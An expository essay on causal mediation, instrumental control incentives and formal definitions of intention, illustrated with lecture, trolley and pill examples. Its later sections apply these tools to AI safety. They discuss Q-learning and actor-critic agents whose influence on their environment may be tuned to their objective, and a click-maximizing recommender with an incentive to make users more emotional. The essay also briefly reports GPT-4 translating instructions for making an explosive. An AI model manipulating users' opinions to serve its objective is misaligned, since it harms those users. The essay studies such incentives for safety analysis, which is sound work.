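Even if the equations are not linear, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect whenever U is the sum of one part that depends on D and the background factors and another that depends on X and the background factors. The direct effect then comes only from the first part and the indirect effect only from the second. If we delete the term −10DX from the score equation, for example, going online has a natural direct effect of +20, a natural indirect effect of −15 and a total effect of +5. The attendance equation does not need to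 change, even though the three kinds of student respond to the decision in different ways.

### The birth-control pill

Philosophers have discussed direct and indirect effects mainly through an example that Germund Hesslow published in 1976. A birth-control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, through a chemical it produces in the blood. But the pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk, so the question is whether the pill causes thrombosis or prevents it.

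The direct and indirect effects may cancel. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the pill itself causes 2 extra cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women and that pregnancy causes 5 per 10,000 pregnant women. If 40% of women would become pregnant without the pill and none with it, the pill prevents 0.4 × 5 = 2 cases per 10,000 women through pregnancy. Its total effect is then zero, and a trial that compared only the rates of thrombosis would show no difference. In a population where 10% of women would become pregnant without the pill, it would prevent only 0.5 cases, and its total effect would be 1.5 extra cases per 10,000 women.

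Pearl concludes that the direct effect is the more useful quantity for science, because it reflects a stable biological relationship and does not vary with marital status or anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy. The direct effect is 2 in both populations of the numerical example, but natural direct effects can vary with the distribution of the intermediate variable. If only 40% of the lecturer's students attended when the lectures were offline, the natural direct effect of going online would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 instead of 12, although the score equation would be the same. With interaction, only the controlled effects are the same across populations that share the equation for U.

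Before Pearl's definitions, philosophers debated whether the pill has two effects on thrombosis. Weinberger reconstructs the debate from the work of Ellery Eells and Nancy Cartwright, who both held that causes change the probabilities of their effects among people who are alike in other relevant respects. Eells accepted that the pill affects pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that both affect thrombosis, but he denied that the pill was relevant to thrombosis in two ways in any one population.

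Cartwright thought that averaging over all women hid the pill's true role. She proposed holding pregnancy fixed for those women whose pregnancy or lack of it was not due to the pill. She argued that we can pick out these women only if we know what caused what in each individual case, because women who are otherwise alike may differ by chance in whether they become pregnant.

An example from Eells and Sober shows what can go wrong when one holds an intermediate variable fixed. You call a friend, the phone rings and the friend answers. Given that the phone rings, it makes no difference to whether the friend answers that you are the one calling, since the friend cannot tell who it is. But it would be wrong to conclude that your call has no effect on whether the friend answers, because the call can make the phone ring.

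Weinberger thinks both sides were wrong to look for the two effects in differences between women. The natural effects compare what would happen to the same woman in different hypothetical situations. The lecture example supports his view. A student who attends only if the lectures are not online has a natural direct effect of +10 and a natural indirect effect of −30, and we can define both numbers without referring to other students or to chance.

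### Net effects, component effects and kinds of cause

In *A Tale of Two Effects*, Hitchcock (2001) resolves the puzzle by arguing that "effect" has two meanings. The pill's net effect is its overall influence on thrombosis, and its component effects are its influences along particular routes. We hesitate to say that the pill prevents thrombosis because the sentence does not specify which kind of effect we mean. *Routes, Processes, and Chance Lowering Causes* (2004) gives another example: moderate drinking raises levels of both "good" cholesterol, which protects the heart, and homocysteine, which harms it.

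The distinction between direct, indirect and total effects fits Hitchcock's pluralist view in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) that philosophers should describe the many ways events can depend on one another rather than look for the one causal relation. Kim (2015) raises a problem for Hitchcock's arguments and proposes a theory meant to accommodate both Hitchcock's view and Eells's.

Weinberger makes two criticisms of Hitchcock's account. First, in some models a component effect is just a controlled direct effect, so there is one for each value of the intermediate variable, and Hitchcock doesn't say which one matters. Second, Hitchcock doesn't explain how component effects are related to the net (total) effect. Pearl's identities relate the two, at least for the natural effects, but they don't show that Hitchcock was wrong to separate component effects from the net effect. The total effect can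 be zero even when the effects along each path are large, and someone who asks about the pill may want to know the total effect or the effect along a particular path.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) draws related distinctions between kinds of cause. A variable X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y when everything else is free to respond. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a given set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while we hold all the other variables in the set at some fixed values. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while we hold the variables outside that chain fixed.

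When the pill's effects cancel, the pill is a contributing cause of thrombosis but not a total cause. In a model with both pregnancy and the blood chemical, holding either one fixed reveals the effect that runs through the other.

Woodward's categories identify whether there is an influence, whereas direct and indirect effects measure its size. Weinberger adds that a direct effect always implies a direct cause, but not vice versa. For example, the drug is a direct cause of the aspirin patient's recovery because it makes a difference when the patient has aspirin, but its natural direct effect on this patient is zero.

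### "Direct" depends on the variables chosen

An arrow from D to U means only that the model has no variable in between. If we add one, the direct effect becomes indirect. Let V = 1 if a student watches the recordings, and suppose that every student watches them whenever they are available, so V = D. The score equation becomes

U = 40 + 30X + 20V − 10VX.

Every student's score under each decision is the same as before, but the decision now acts only through attendance (X) and viewing (V). If we put the lectures online while holding both at their values under D = 0, the average score stays at 64, so the natural direct effect is zero. It was +12 in a model without V. In a model that also leaves out X, all of the decision's influence counts as direct, so the direct effect equals the total effect of +2.

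So the same decision in the same world has a direct effect of 2, 12 or 0, depending on the model. The natural direct effect is what the decision would do if its influence on certain named variables were switched off. The different values would be a serious problem if "direct" were meant to describe how things work at the most basic level, since almost any influence turns out to have further steps when examined closely. If we say "not through attendance" instead of "direct", the answer is 12 in both models that contain attendance.

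The effect through attendance is −15 whether or not we include V, because in both models we leave the decision at D = 0 and change only attendance. Weinberger makes the same point about the pill. A researcher can define its effect through pregnancy without knowing about the blood chemical, and the definition would make sense even if there were nothing between the pill and the clot.

We can leave a variable out of the model provided it does not affect both the intermediate variable and the outcome. If some students stopped attending because they watched the recordings, while others with the same access did not watch them, viewing (V) would affect both attendance (X) and the score (U). A model without V would then omit a common cause of X and U, and its background factors would no longer be independent.

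### Hiding a decision, and hiring without knowledge of sex

The natural effects help in deciding how to carry out an action or whom to tell about it. Pearl considers a firm choosing whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. If the competitor reacts as though the firm had done nothing, the firm gets U_{1,X_0}, and the natural direct effect is its gain over doing nothing. If the firm instead bluffs, as in the previous section, its gain or loss is the natural indirect effect.

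The value of secrecy is the reverse indirect effect, not the natural direct effect. If the lecturer recorded the lectures secretly, the average score would be 12 points higher than with no recordings (the natural direct effect), but only 10 points higher than with recordings that everyone knows about (the reverse indirect effect, 76 − 66). The lecturer should therefore give up at most 10 points to keep the plan secret. The reverse indirect effect is also the relevant number for a firm that has already made a decision and only has to choose whether to announce it.

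A more detailed model could include a variable for what the competitor believes, and concealment would then be an ordinary intervention on that variable. Pearl acknowledges this but considers the extra variable unnecessary. With natural effects, the firm can evaluate the plan in a simple model that contains only things it can measure directly.

Pearl's other example comes from discrimination law. Here D is an applicant's sex rather than a decision, X is the applicant's qualifications and U is whether the employer hires the applicant. An American court ruled in 1996 that the central question is whether the employer "would have taken the same action" if the employee's sex, race or age had been different and everything else had been the same. Pearl reads this as a question about the natural direct effect. For a change from male to female, this effect is how much the hiring of men would change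 if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if men had the qualifications of women but employers still treated them as men.

Suppose that 80% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants are qualified, and that the employer hires 60% of qualified men, 40% of qualified women and nobody else. It therefore hires 48% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. If the employer treated men as women, it would hire 32% of them, so the direct effect of changing from male to female is −16 percentage points. If it treated women as men, it would hire 30% of them, so the direct effect of the opposite change is +10 points. In *Path-Specific Discrimination*, Weinberger (2022) stresses that opposite changes, such as from black to white and from white to black, have distinct effects. To determine what a rejected woman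 lost, a court should start from her situation and qualifications, and so use the 10-point figure in this example.

Pearl suggests that the indirect effect could also predict what would happen if the law prohibited employers from asking about sex and they had no other way to find out. Any remaining difference in hiring would come from qualifications. In the example, the indirect effect of the move from male to female is 30 − 48 = −18 percentage points. This prediction is correct if the employer would treat all applicants as it now treats men. If it would treat them all as it now treats women, 32% of men and 20% of women would be hired, a gap of 12 points. The policymaker cannot learn from the old hiring data which of these would happen, because the employer knew the sex of every applicant in them.

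## Instrumental control incentives: when acting through a variable matters to an agent

A decision can affect utility partly through a variable X, and that part of the effect may or may not matter to the agent. Carey and colleagues introduced the instrumental control incentive in 2020 to distinguish the two cases. The name refers to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else.

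### Useful control and possible control

Carey and colleagues start from two simpler questions. The first is whether controlling X would be useful, which we check by comparing U with U_x. With the lectures online, the average score is 66, and it would be 80 if everyone attended, so controlling attendance would be useful to the lecturer. The second is whether the decision can change X, which we check by comparing X with X_d. Attendance is 30% with the lectures online and would be 80% otherwise, so the lecturer can change it.

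Both answers can be yes without there being an instrumental control incentive. In the earlier variant, going online makes some students drop from attending all lectures to half, while the score depends only on whether a student attends any. If some students never come, getting them to attend would be useful, and the decision does affect attendance, but it cannot get those students to attend. The nested response U_{X_d} combines the two questions because it gives X only values that the agent's decision could produce.

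*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same test as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The lecturer would then have one switch for attendance and another for recordings. With the recordings switched on, the average score is 66 if the attendance switch is set to "online" and 76, the average of U_{X_0}, if set to "offline". The attendance switch matters to the lecturer, so there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

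### The definition and its quantifiers

In the 2020 version, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there are a decision context c and a decision d such that

E[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E[U | c].

Both sides are averages over the background factors that are compatible with c, the values the agent observes, with the optimal policy in place.

The condition must hold for every optimal policy because an agent might do equally well without using X. Suppose a lecturer can announce a change of room by email or in person, and all students find out either way. Let X be the arrival of the email. Sending the email works through X, but announcing the change in person is also optimal and does not use X, so there is no incentive on X.

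In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues define an incentive on X in a specific context c. The incentive exists if the inequality holds in that context for all optimal policies. The 2020 wording seems weaker because different optimal policies could satisfy the inequality in different contexts. With a single decision, however, both definitions give the same result for whether there is an incentive on X in at least one context.

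To see why, suppose that in each context there is an optimal policy that satisfies the inequality for no d. We can then build a policy that acts in each context as one of those policies does there. The new policy is also optimal, because a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses optimally in every context that can occur. But it doesn't satisfy the inequality in any context, so there is no incentive under the 2020 version either.

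The published 2021 definition leaves open whether the inequality must hold for every d or only for some d. Requiring it for every d would make the concept empty. If a policy does not randomize, d can be the decision the policy already takes, and then U_{X_d} equals U. Since there is always an optimal policy that does not randomize, there would be no instrumental control incentive on any variable. Requiring the inequality only for some d also fits the proof in Everitt and colleagues' appendix, which uses only d = 0.

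It still matters whether the same d must change average utility under every optimal policy. Suppose recordings add 18 points for an absent student instead of 20, so that U = 40 + 30X + 18D − 10DX. Both decisions now give an average utility of 64, so both are optimal. U_{X_1} averages 49 for a lecturer who stays offline, and U_{X_0} averages 74 for one who goes online. The 2020 version lets d depend on the policy, so there is an incentive on attendance. If the same d had to work for both policies, there would be no incentive, because d = 0 changes nothing for the offline lecturer and d = 1 changes nothing for the online one. The 2020 version gives the more sensible answer, since attendance matters to the lecturer under either decision.

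### An indirect effect measured from the agent's own decision

According to Everitt and colleagues, an instrumental control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect through X under every optimal policy. This effect is measured from the decision the policy takes. The lecturer goes online, so the relevant effect is the +10 from restoring the old attendance, not the −15 we get by starting from D = 0. If a policy randomizes, the difference between the two sides of the inequality is an average of natural indirect effects, one for each decision the policy might take in that context.

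A natural indirect effect measured from the wrong baseline decision can be zero even when an incentive exists. In Pearl's aspirin example, X = D and U = DX, where D is the drug, X is aspirin and U is recovery. A doctor who wants the patient to recover gives the drug, and U = 1. With the drug but without the aspirin, U would be 0, so there is an incentive on aspirin. The natural indirect effect measured from D = 0 is nevertheless zero.

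### What a graph can rule out

Often we know which variables influence which, but not the equations. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has one. They prove that a graph admits one exactly when a chain of arrows leads from D through X to a utility variable.

**If no chain runs from D through X to U, there is no instrumental control incentive on X.** In a graph without cycles, we can join any chain from D to X to any chain from X to U, so if the full chain is missing, either D does not lead to X or X does not lead to U. In both cases, as shown earlier, U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) for all background factors ε. The two averages are therefore equal in every context, under any policy and for every d.

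If the graph contains such a chain, there is an instrumental control incentive on X in some model. Let every variable take the values 0 and 1. Each variable on the chain after D copies the one before it, and all variables off the chain are 0. The graph may contain other arrows, but they have no influence in this model. Since U = D, the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives U = 1. Now let d = 0, so X_0 = 0. If we set X to 0 while D stays at 1, every later variable on the chain copies the 0, so U_{X_0} = 0, while U = 1.

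For the graph of the lecture example, this construction gives a model in which students attend only if the lectures are online, and in which their score depends only on attendance. The model shows that the graph alone cannot rule out an incentive on attendance, though it isn't a plausible description of students.

Without a chain, there is therefore no incentive, whatever the equations and probabilities are, but a chain shows only that an incentive is possible. In the variant where students drop from all lectures to half, the chain exists but the incentive does not. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows one. He suggests that a proof might resemble a known result about probabilities, which says that variables are almost always dependent when a graph allows them to be.

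Even if such a result held for incentives, it would not measure their strength. A difference of a thousandth of a point satisfies the inequality just as a difference of ten points does. The criterion is most useful to designers who know a system's structure but not its exact behavior. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the structure, because much of it follows from their choice of objective and inputs.

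Every arrow in the graph must represent a causal relationship, not only a probabilistic one. Suppose Mr. Jones turns on a sprinkler to water his lawn. Water flows through the pipe and a lamp lights on the control panel exactly when the sprinkler is on. The water and the lamp have the same statistical relationship to the decision and to the wet lawn, but Mr. Jones has an instrumental control incentive only on the water. A diagram with arrows from the decision to the water and to the lawn, and no arrow from the water to the lawn, would give the right probabilities under every policy yet wrongly rule out this incentive. Everitt and colleagues require a fully causal diagram because, as they show, the weaker causal conditions that Heckerman and Shachter proposed for influence diagrams would allow this one.

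### Value of control

An earlier attempt to identify what an agent has reason to influence used a different concept. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an "intervention incentive" as a positive value of control, a concept from decision analysis. X has positive value of control if the agent could expect more utility by choosing the equation for X as well as its own decision:

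max over policies of E[U] < max over policies and equations g of E[U_g],

where U_g is the utility after g replaces the equation for X. The new equation may use only the direct causes of X and its background factor. A lecturer with this power would make everyone attend and put the lectures online, for an average of 80. That is 14 points more than the best average without it.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. For example, a chess player would value control over whether the opponent resigns, but may have no move that makes the opponent resign. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Physical activity affects fitness, so control over activity would be valuable to the program, but in their model the recommendation does not affect how active the person is.

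X meets the graphical criterion for value of control if a chain of arrows leads from X to a utility variable after we delete the arrows into the decision D from observations that an optimal policy can ignore. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the sprinkler example, Mr. Jones sees a weather forecast and notices whether the newspaper has arrived. A policy could make watering depend on the newspaper, creating a chain from the newspaper to the grass. But he gains nothing from such a policy, so we delete the arrow from the newspaper to the watering decision, and the newspaper has no value of control. The forecast does have value of control, because Mr. Jones would benefit from making it more accurate.

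The proof again has two directions. Suppose no chain from X to U remains after the deletions, and the agent is given an arbitrary new equation for X. The changed model has an optimal policy that ignores the useless observations. Under this policy, X does not affect utility, so the agent would do equally well with the old equation, and controlling X has no value.

Suppose a chain remains. If it avoids D, let X normally be 0 and let each later variable on the chain copy the one before it. Setting X to 1 then raises utility from 0 to 1. If the chain passes through D, control can be valuable because it improves the agent's information. For instance, if the forecast were always blank and Mr. Jones could choose its equation, he would make it report the weather.

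The criterion for an instrumental control incentive doesn't require these deletions. In a graph without cycles, a chain that starts at D cannot return to D, so it never uses an arrow from an observation into D. For any X other than D, a graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it admits value of control for X and has a chain from D to X. Decision analysts call a variable that the decision can affect *responsive*.

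Everitt and colleagues describe instrumental control incentives as a refinement of value of control, limited to what the agent is "both able and willing to control". This is correct for graphs, but in a particular model either concept can apply without the other. The copying model above has an instrumental control incentive on X but no value of control, because the agent already gets the highest possible utility of 1. In the variant with all, half or no lectures, attendance has value of control and responds to the decision, but there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

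### What the sign tells

The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance even though the optimal decision lowers attendance, which hurts scores, because the definition requires only that the two averages differ, in either direction. This matches Everitt and colleagues' informal question of whether it would matter if the agent could choose the decision's influence on X separately from its other effects. It would matter a great deal to the lecturer, but the best choice would be to raise attendance, whereas going online lowers it.

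If E[U_{X_d} | c] is below E[U | c], the agent benefits from X being as it is rather than as it would be under d. If it is above, the agent's own decision lowers expected utility through X, compared with d. Carey at one point describes the incentive as a decrease in performance when X takes its alternative value, which fits only the first case. Under a definition with "less than" in place of "not equal", there would be no incentive on attendance in the lecture example.

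The sign can depend on which alternative we consider. Suppose the lecturer could also lecture at seven in the morning without recording, and only 10% of students would attend. The optimal decision is still to go online at the usual time. With recordings, a student scores 60 points, plus 20 for attending, which gives the following averages.

| Attendance as it would be with | Share attending | Average score with recordings | Difference from 66 |
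|---|---|---|---|
| Online lectures (the actual decision) | 30% | 66 | 0 |
| Lectures at the usual time, not online | 80% | 76 | +10 |
| Early lectures, not online | 10% | 62 | −4 |

A positive difference is possible only if the decision also affects utility other than through X. If all of the decision's influence passes through X, then U_{X_d} equals U_d. No d can give a higher expected utility than an optimal decision, so the difference cannot be positive.

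In the lecture example, the other route is the recordings. A lecturer who took the lectures offline would gain 10 points from higher attendance but lose 12 from the missing recordings. In general, a positive difference means that an agent who switched to d would lose at least as much by other routes as it would gain through X. It also means that the agent would benefit from another way of changing X, as the lecturer would from recording in secret.

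### Effects that cancel and effects that back each other up

Because the definition compares averages, effects on individual cases can cancel. Suppose that 20% of students always attend, 20% never do, 30% attend only if the lectures are not online and 30% attend only if they are. Attendance is 50% under either decision. The average score is 55 without online lectures and 70 with them, so the lecturer goes online. U_{X_0} also averages 70, so there is no instrumental control incentive on attendance.

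Yet restoring the old attendance would change the scores of 60% of the students. Those who attend only if the lectures are not online would gain 20 points each, and those who attend only if the lectures are online would lose 20. These changes might matter to a student, but the lecturer has no reason to care about them because the lecturer's utility depends only on the average score.

The incentive returns if the lecturer observes each student's type and can decide for each student separately. The lecturer would withhold online access from students who attend only if the lectures are not online. These students would score 70, but only 40 if they still had no access and stayed away, as they would with access. The lecturer would grant access to students who attend only if the lectures are online. They would score 80, but only 60 if they still had access and stayed away, as they would without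 it. The effects in the two groups no longer cancel because the definition compares averages within each context.

Two variables can also matter jointly when neither has an incentive on its own. Suppose an announcement goes out by email and text message at the same time, and either is enough to inform a student. Let D = 1 if the lecturer sends the announcement and U = 1 if the student is informed. If only the email failed to arrive, as it would under D = 0, the student would still get the text message. The same holds if only the text message failed, so neither has an incentive on its own. If both failed to arrive, U would fall from 1 to 0.

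Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, which covers this case. For a set, we simultaneously give all its members the values they would have under d. A graph admits an incentive on a set if a chain from D to a utility variable passes through at least one member. Testing two variables one at a time is therefore not enough to show that an agent has no reason to act through either.

### Trivial cases and the choice of model

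The definition allows X to be the decision D itself, in which case X_d is simply d and U_{X_d} becomes U_d. There is then an incentive on D whenever the choice of decision matters. In the lecture example, the comparison is between 64 and 66. The case where X is U is just as trivial, since setting U to U_d also gives U_d. The theorem in the 2021 paper includes both cases, and its proof allows X to be D. Carey's later proof assumes that the variables in question are not decisions.

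A more serious difficulty is that the same machine can have an incentive in one model and not in another. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. We can model the whole program as an agent whose utility is the reward. Its action affects the next situation, which affects the reward, so the graph admits an incentive on the next situation.

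Alternatively, we can treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the present situation and the action but not on what happens next, so the next situation is not on any chain from the decision to the utility, and the criterion rules out an incentive to control it. The program does the same thing in both models, and Carey warns that any harmful influence on the next situation may still be finely tuned to the program's objective.

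Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case with two learning components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's utility is the score, so by the criterion, the actor has no incentive to control the state of the environment. But the critic learns to predict the actual reward, so its scores lead the actor to act as if it were trying to control the state. The single-agent analysis does not capture this because it treats the critic as a fixed part of the environment, although the critic adapts to the results of the actor's actions.

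## Incentive, side effect and intention

An instrumental control incentive on X requires only that expected utility would change if X took the value it would have under another decision. The definition therefore covers both variables an agent depends on and variables whose change it merely tolerates, as the lecturer tolerates lower attendance. Ethics and law often treat these two cases very differently, and several definitions of intention are meant to distinguish them.

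### Two trolley cases

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. Most people think it is reasonable to pull the switch but wrong to push the man.

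Let D = 1 if the bystander acts, X = 1 if the one person dies and S = 1 if the five survive. If utility is the number of people alive at the end, then

U = 5S + (1 − X).

At the switch, both outcomes follow directly from the decision, so S = D and X = D. On the footbridge, they depend on whether the man's body blocks the track. Let B = 1 if it does. Then B = D, S = B and X = B. In both cases, acting gives a utility of 5 and doing nothing gives 1, so acting is the only optimal decision.

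Now suppose the bystander acts, but the one person lives, as he would have if the bystander had done nothing. Then U_{X_0} = 5 + 1 = 6. Restoring his life raises utility by one, so the decision lowers utility through his death in both the switch and footbridge cases. If we instead restore the unblocked track in the footbridge case, the trolley passes the man and kills the five, so U_{B_0} = 1. Utility falls by four, so the blocking is a means to the bystander's end.

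X and B both meet the definition of an instrumental control incentive because 6 and 1 both differ from 5, but the differences have opposite signs.

Some side effects make no difference to the agent's utility. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob doesn't care about the car, he has no instrumental control incentive on it. If he regrets its loss, the loss lowers his utility and he does have the incentive, even though he didn't start the fire to destroy the car.

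### Removing an effect or guaranteeing it

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) defines intention by deleting variables from the model. An agent intends a set of variables to take the values it foresees if deleting the set would change the optimal policy and deleting any smaller part of it would not. A small penalty for departing from the default action breaks ties in favor of doing nothing.

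The bystander would still pull the switch if doing so did not kill the one person, so the death is unintended, but would have no reason to pull it if doing so did not save the five. On the footbridge, the bystander would not push the man if the man could not block the track, so the bystander intends for him to block it.

The paper reaches the same result for a case with the same equations, though it does not use the footbridge itself. In the paper's case, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. The agent intends to hit him but not to kill him.

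Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, guarantee the effect instead of deleting it. An agent who chooses d intends to affect X if some alternative d' would be at least as good, provided that X still took the value it has under d:

E[U_d] ≤ max over d' of E[U_{d',X_d}].

The expression on the right is a nested potential response with two indices. The incentive test keeps the agent's decision and gives X its value under the alternative, whereas this test switches to the alternative and keeps X at its value under the agent's decision. In the footbridge example, if the track were blocked anyway, doing nothing would give a utility of 5, the same as pushing, so the bystander intends the blocking. If the man were going to die anyway, but without blocking the track, doing nothing would give 0, so the bystander does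 not intend his death.

We can compare the tests using the four combinations of decision and intermediate variable from earlier sections. The 2015 definition does not specify what remains when a variable is deleted. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the man in the loop case as hit but not killed, so in the table we assume that a deleted variable takes the value it would have under D = 0. In every row, the agent chooses D = 1 and X is the variable named.

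| Variable | U_{0,X_0} | U_{0,X_1} | U_{1,X_0} | U_{1,X_1} | Incentive | Intended (2015) | Intended (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, in either trolley case | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Blocked track, footbridge | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Attendance, lecture example | 64 | 49 | 76 | 66 | yes | no | no |
| Aspirin, with a drug that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
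| Forwarded email | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no | yes |

There is an incentive if the third and fourth numbers differ. The agent intends the effect under the 2015 test if the third number is no higher than the first, and under the 2018 test if the second number is at least as high as the fourth.

In Pearl's aspirin example, the doctor would have no reason to give the drug if the patient did not then take aspirin. But if the patient were going to take aspirin anyway, the doctor would still have to give the drug, so by the 2018 test the doctor does not intend the aspirin.

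The reverse is true when a class representative forwards the lecturer's email. If the forwarded copy were going to arrive anyway, the lecturer would not need to write, so the 2018 test counts the forwarding as intended. But once the lecturer has written, the forwarding makes no difference to the lecturer, so there is no incentive on it.

In Weinberger's terms, the incentive depends on whether the path through X makes a necessary contribution, while the 2018 test depends on whether the path's sufficient contribution is as large as the decision's whole advantage. The two contributions differ when the decision and X interact, as in the last three rows. Neither of the last two verdicts clearly matches what we mean by intention. A doctor who knows that the drug works only with aspirin would probably say that getting the patient to take aspirin was part of the plan.

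### Several reasons, and the choice of alternatives

An agent may act for two reasons, neither of which explains the decision by itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that the person on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Pulling the switch leaves 15 people alive. Doing nothing would leave 6 alive if the five were going to survive anyway, and 10 if the one were going to die anyway. Doing nothing would be as good as pulling the switch only if both outcomes were guaranteed.

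The 2018 definition therefore allows X to belong to a larger set of variables, as long as no smaller part of the set passes the test. The bystander intends both to save the five and to kill the one. The nested quantity also shows that the death is now useful, since restoring the person's life would reduce the number of survivors from 15 to 6.

The requirement that the set be as small as possible can exclude effects that an agent welcomes. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student can study to get good grades, which lead to a job. Studying lowers utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10, so studying gives 19. If the good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would give 20. The grades alone therefore pass the test, so the student does not intend to get the job, even though losing it would lower utility by 10 and there is an incentive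 on it.

Adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment changes the result. If the value of 10 is assigned to that variable instead of to the grades, guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job would stop the student from studying, but guaranteeing only one would not. The student then intends the job as well.

The trolley results also depend on the choice of variables. If the footbridge model uses a single variable for the man being hit and dying, his death stops the trolley in the model. Restoring his life then lowers utility from 5 to 1, and the bystander intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the corresponding model of the loop appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

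Intention also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose that a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1, and that running any program costs 1. The first program supports five schools and four clinics, for a utility of 8, and the second supports two schools and five clinics, for a utility of 6. He chooses the first. If five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the second program would be better, with a utility of 9, so when we consider all alternatives, he intends only the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends both the schools and the clinics. Doing nothing would give 5 if only the schools were guaranteed and 4 if only the clinics were, both less than 8, but it would give 9 if both were guaranteed.

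Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore make the set of alternatives a separate input to the definition. They suggest that the alternative could be the default action, the socially expected one or the morally best one. The incentive definition doesn't need this input because it considers every available decision, but the sign can again depend on which alternative is used for comparison. The first program's four clinics are worth 4 points more than no clinics and 1 point less than the second program's five.

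### Which outcome the agent intends

A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish the two outcomes by requiring that an intended outcome be possible and that no other possible outcome of the same variable have higher expected utility.

Ward and colleagues object to this rule with the example of a recommendation system that tries to keep people watching and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app on. The best outcome for the system is that the user falls asleep. Under the 2018 rule, the system intends only this outcome, which it cannot influence, and not the ordinary watching that it chose its recommendations to produce.

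Their own definition works with individual values of the background factors ε. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there are an alternative policy π' and a set w of values of ε such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π', with X(ε) kept as it is under π for every ε in w].

Both the set w and the set of variables must be as small as possible. For values of ε where the user falls asleep, the outcome is the same whatever the system recommends. Guaranteeing that outcome adds nothing, so w excludes these values.

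The trolley cases involve no chance and only one alternative, so this definition gives the same results as the 2018 test for affecting a variable. The lecturer does not intend lower attendance under this definition either, because no group of students would score higher with offline lectures if they attended as they do when lectures are online. But the lecturer does intend students to watch the recordings, because students would average 76 with offline lectures if they could watch recordings anyway.

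Ward and colleagues prove that a graph allows an agent to intend an outcome of X exactly when it allows an instrumental control incentive on X, that is, when a chain of arrows leads from D through X to a utility variable. So the graph alone cannot distinguish means from unwanted side effects that lower the agent's utility. At the switch, the death is on such a chain because the bystander's utility depends on it.

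All these definitions concern what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent wants, either for their own sake or as a means. Indirect intent also includes the almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intends. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. The sign of the nested difference and the tests for direct intent are not enough to decide such cases, because a court needs to know what the person foresaw.

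### Evidence from people and language models

Earlier experiments found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the ordinary side track, although the same number of people die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute this to the agent's intention to hit the man on the loop. In their own experiment, 100 participants judged 11 versions of the side-track case with different numbers of people on each track, sometimes including the agent's brother. In every version, participants were more likely to think the agent acted to save the people on one track than to kill those on the other.

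A model that combined inferred intentions with the numbers of lives saved and lost predicted the judgments with a correlation of 0.97. But every version had the same layout, so the experiment was more a test of how people infer what an agent wants than of whether they distinguish a means from a side effect.

Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test that does not require knowing the agent's utility. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

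Ward and colleagues tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical help.

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about or made harmlessness matter more. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, just as the gift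 of stolen money in Heckerman and Shachter's example does more than make someone wealthy.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The same distinctions matter for systems that choose what people see online. Carey and colleagues consider a system that selects posts to maximize clicks over some period. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The system might gain from making users more emotional if that made their clicks easier to predict.

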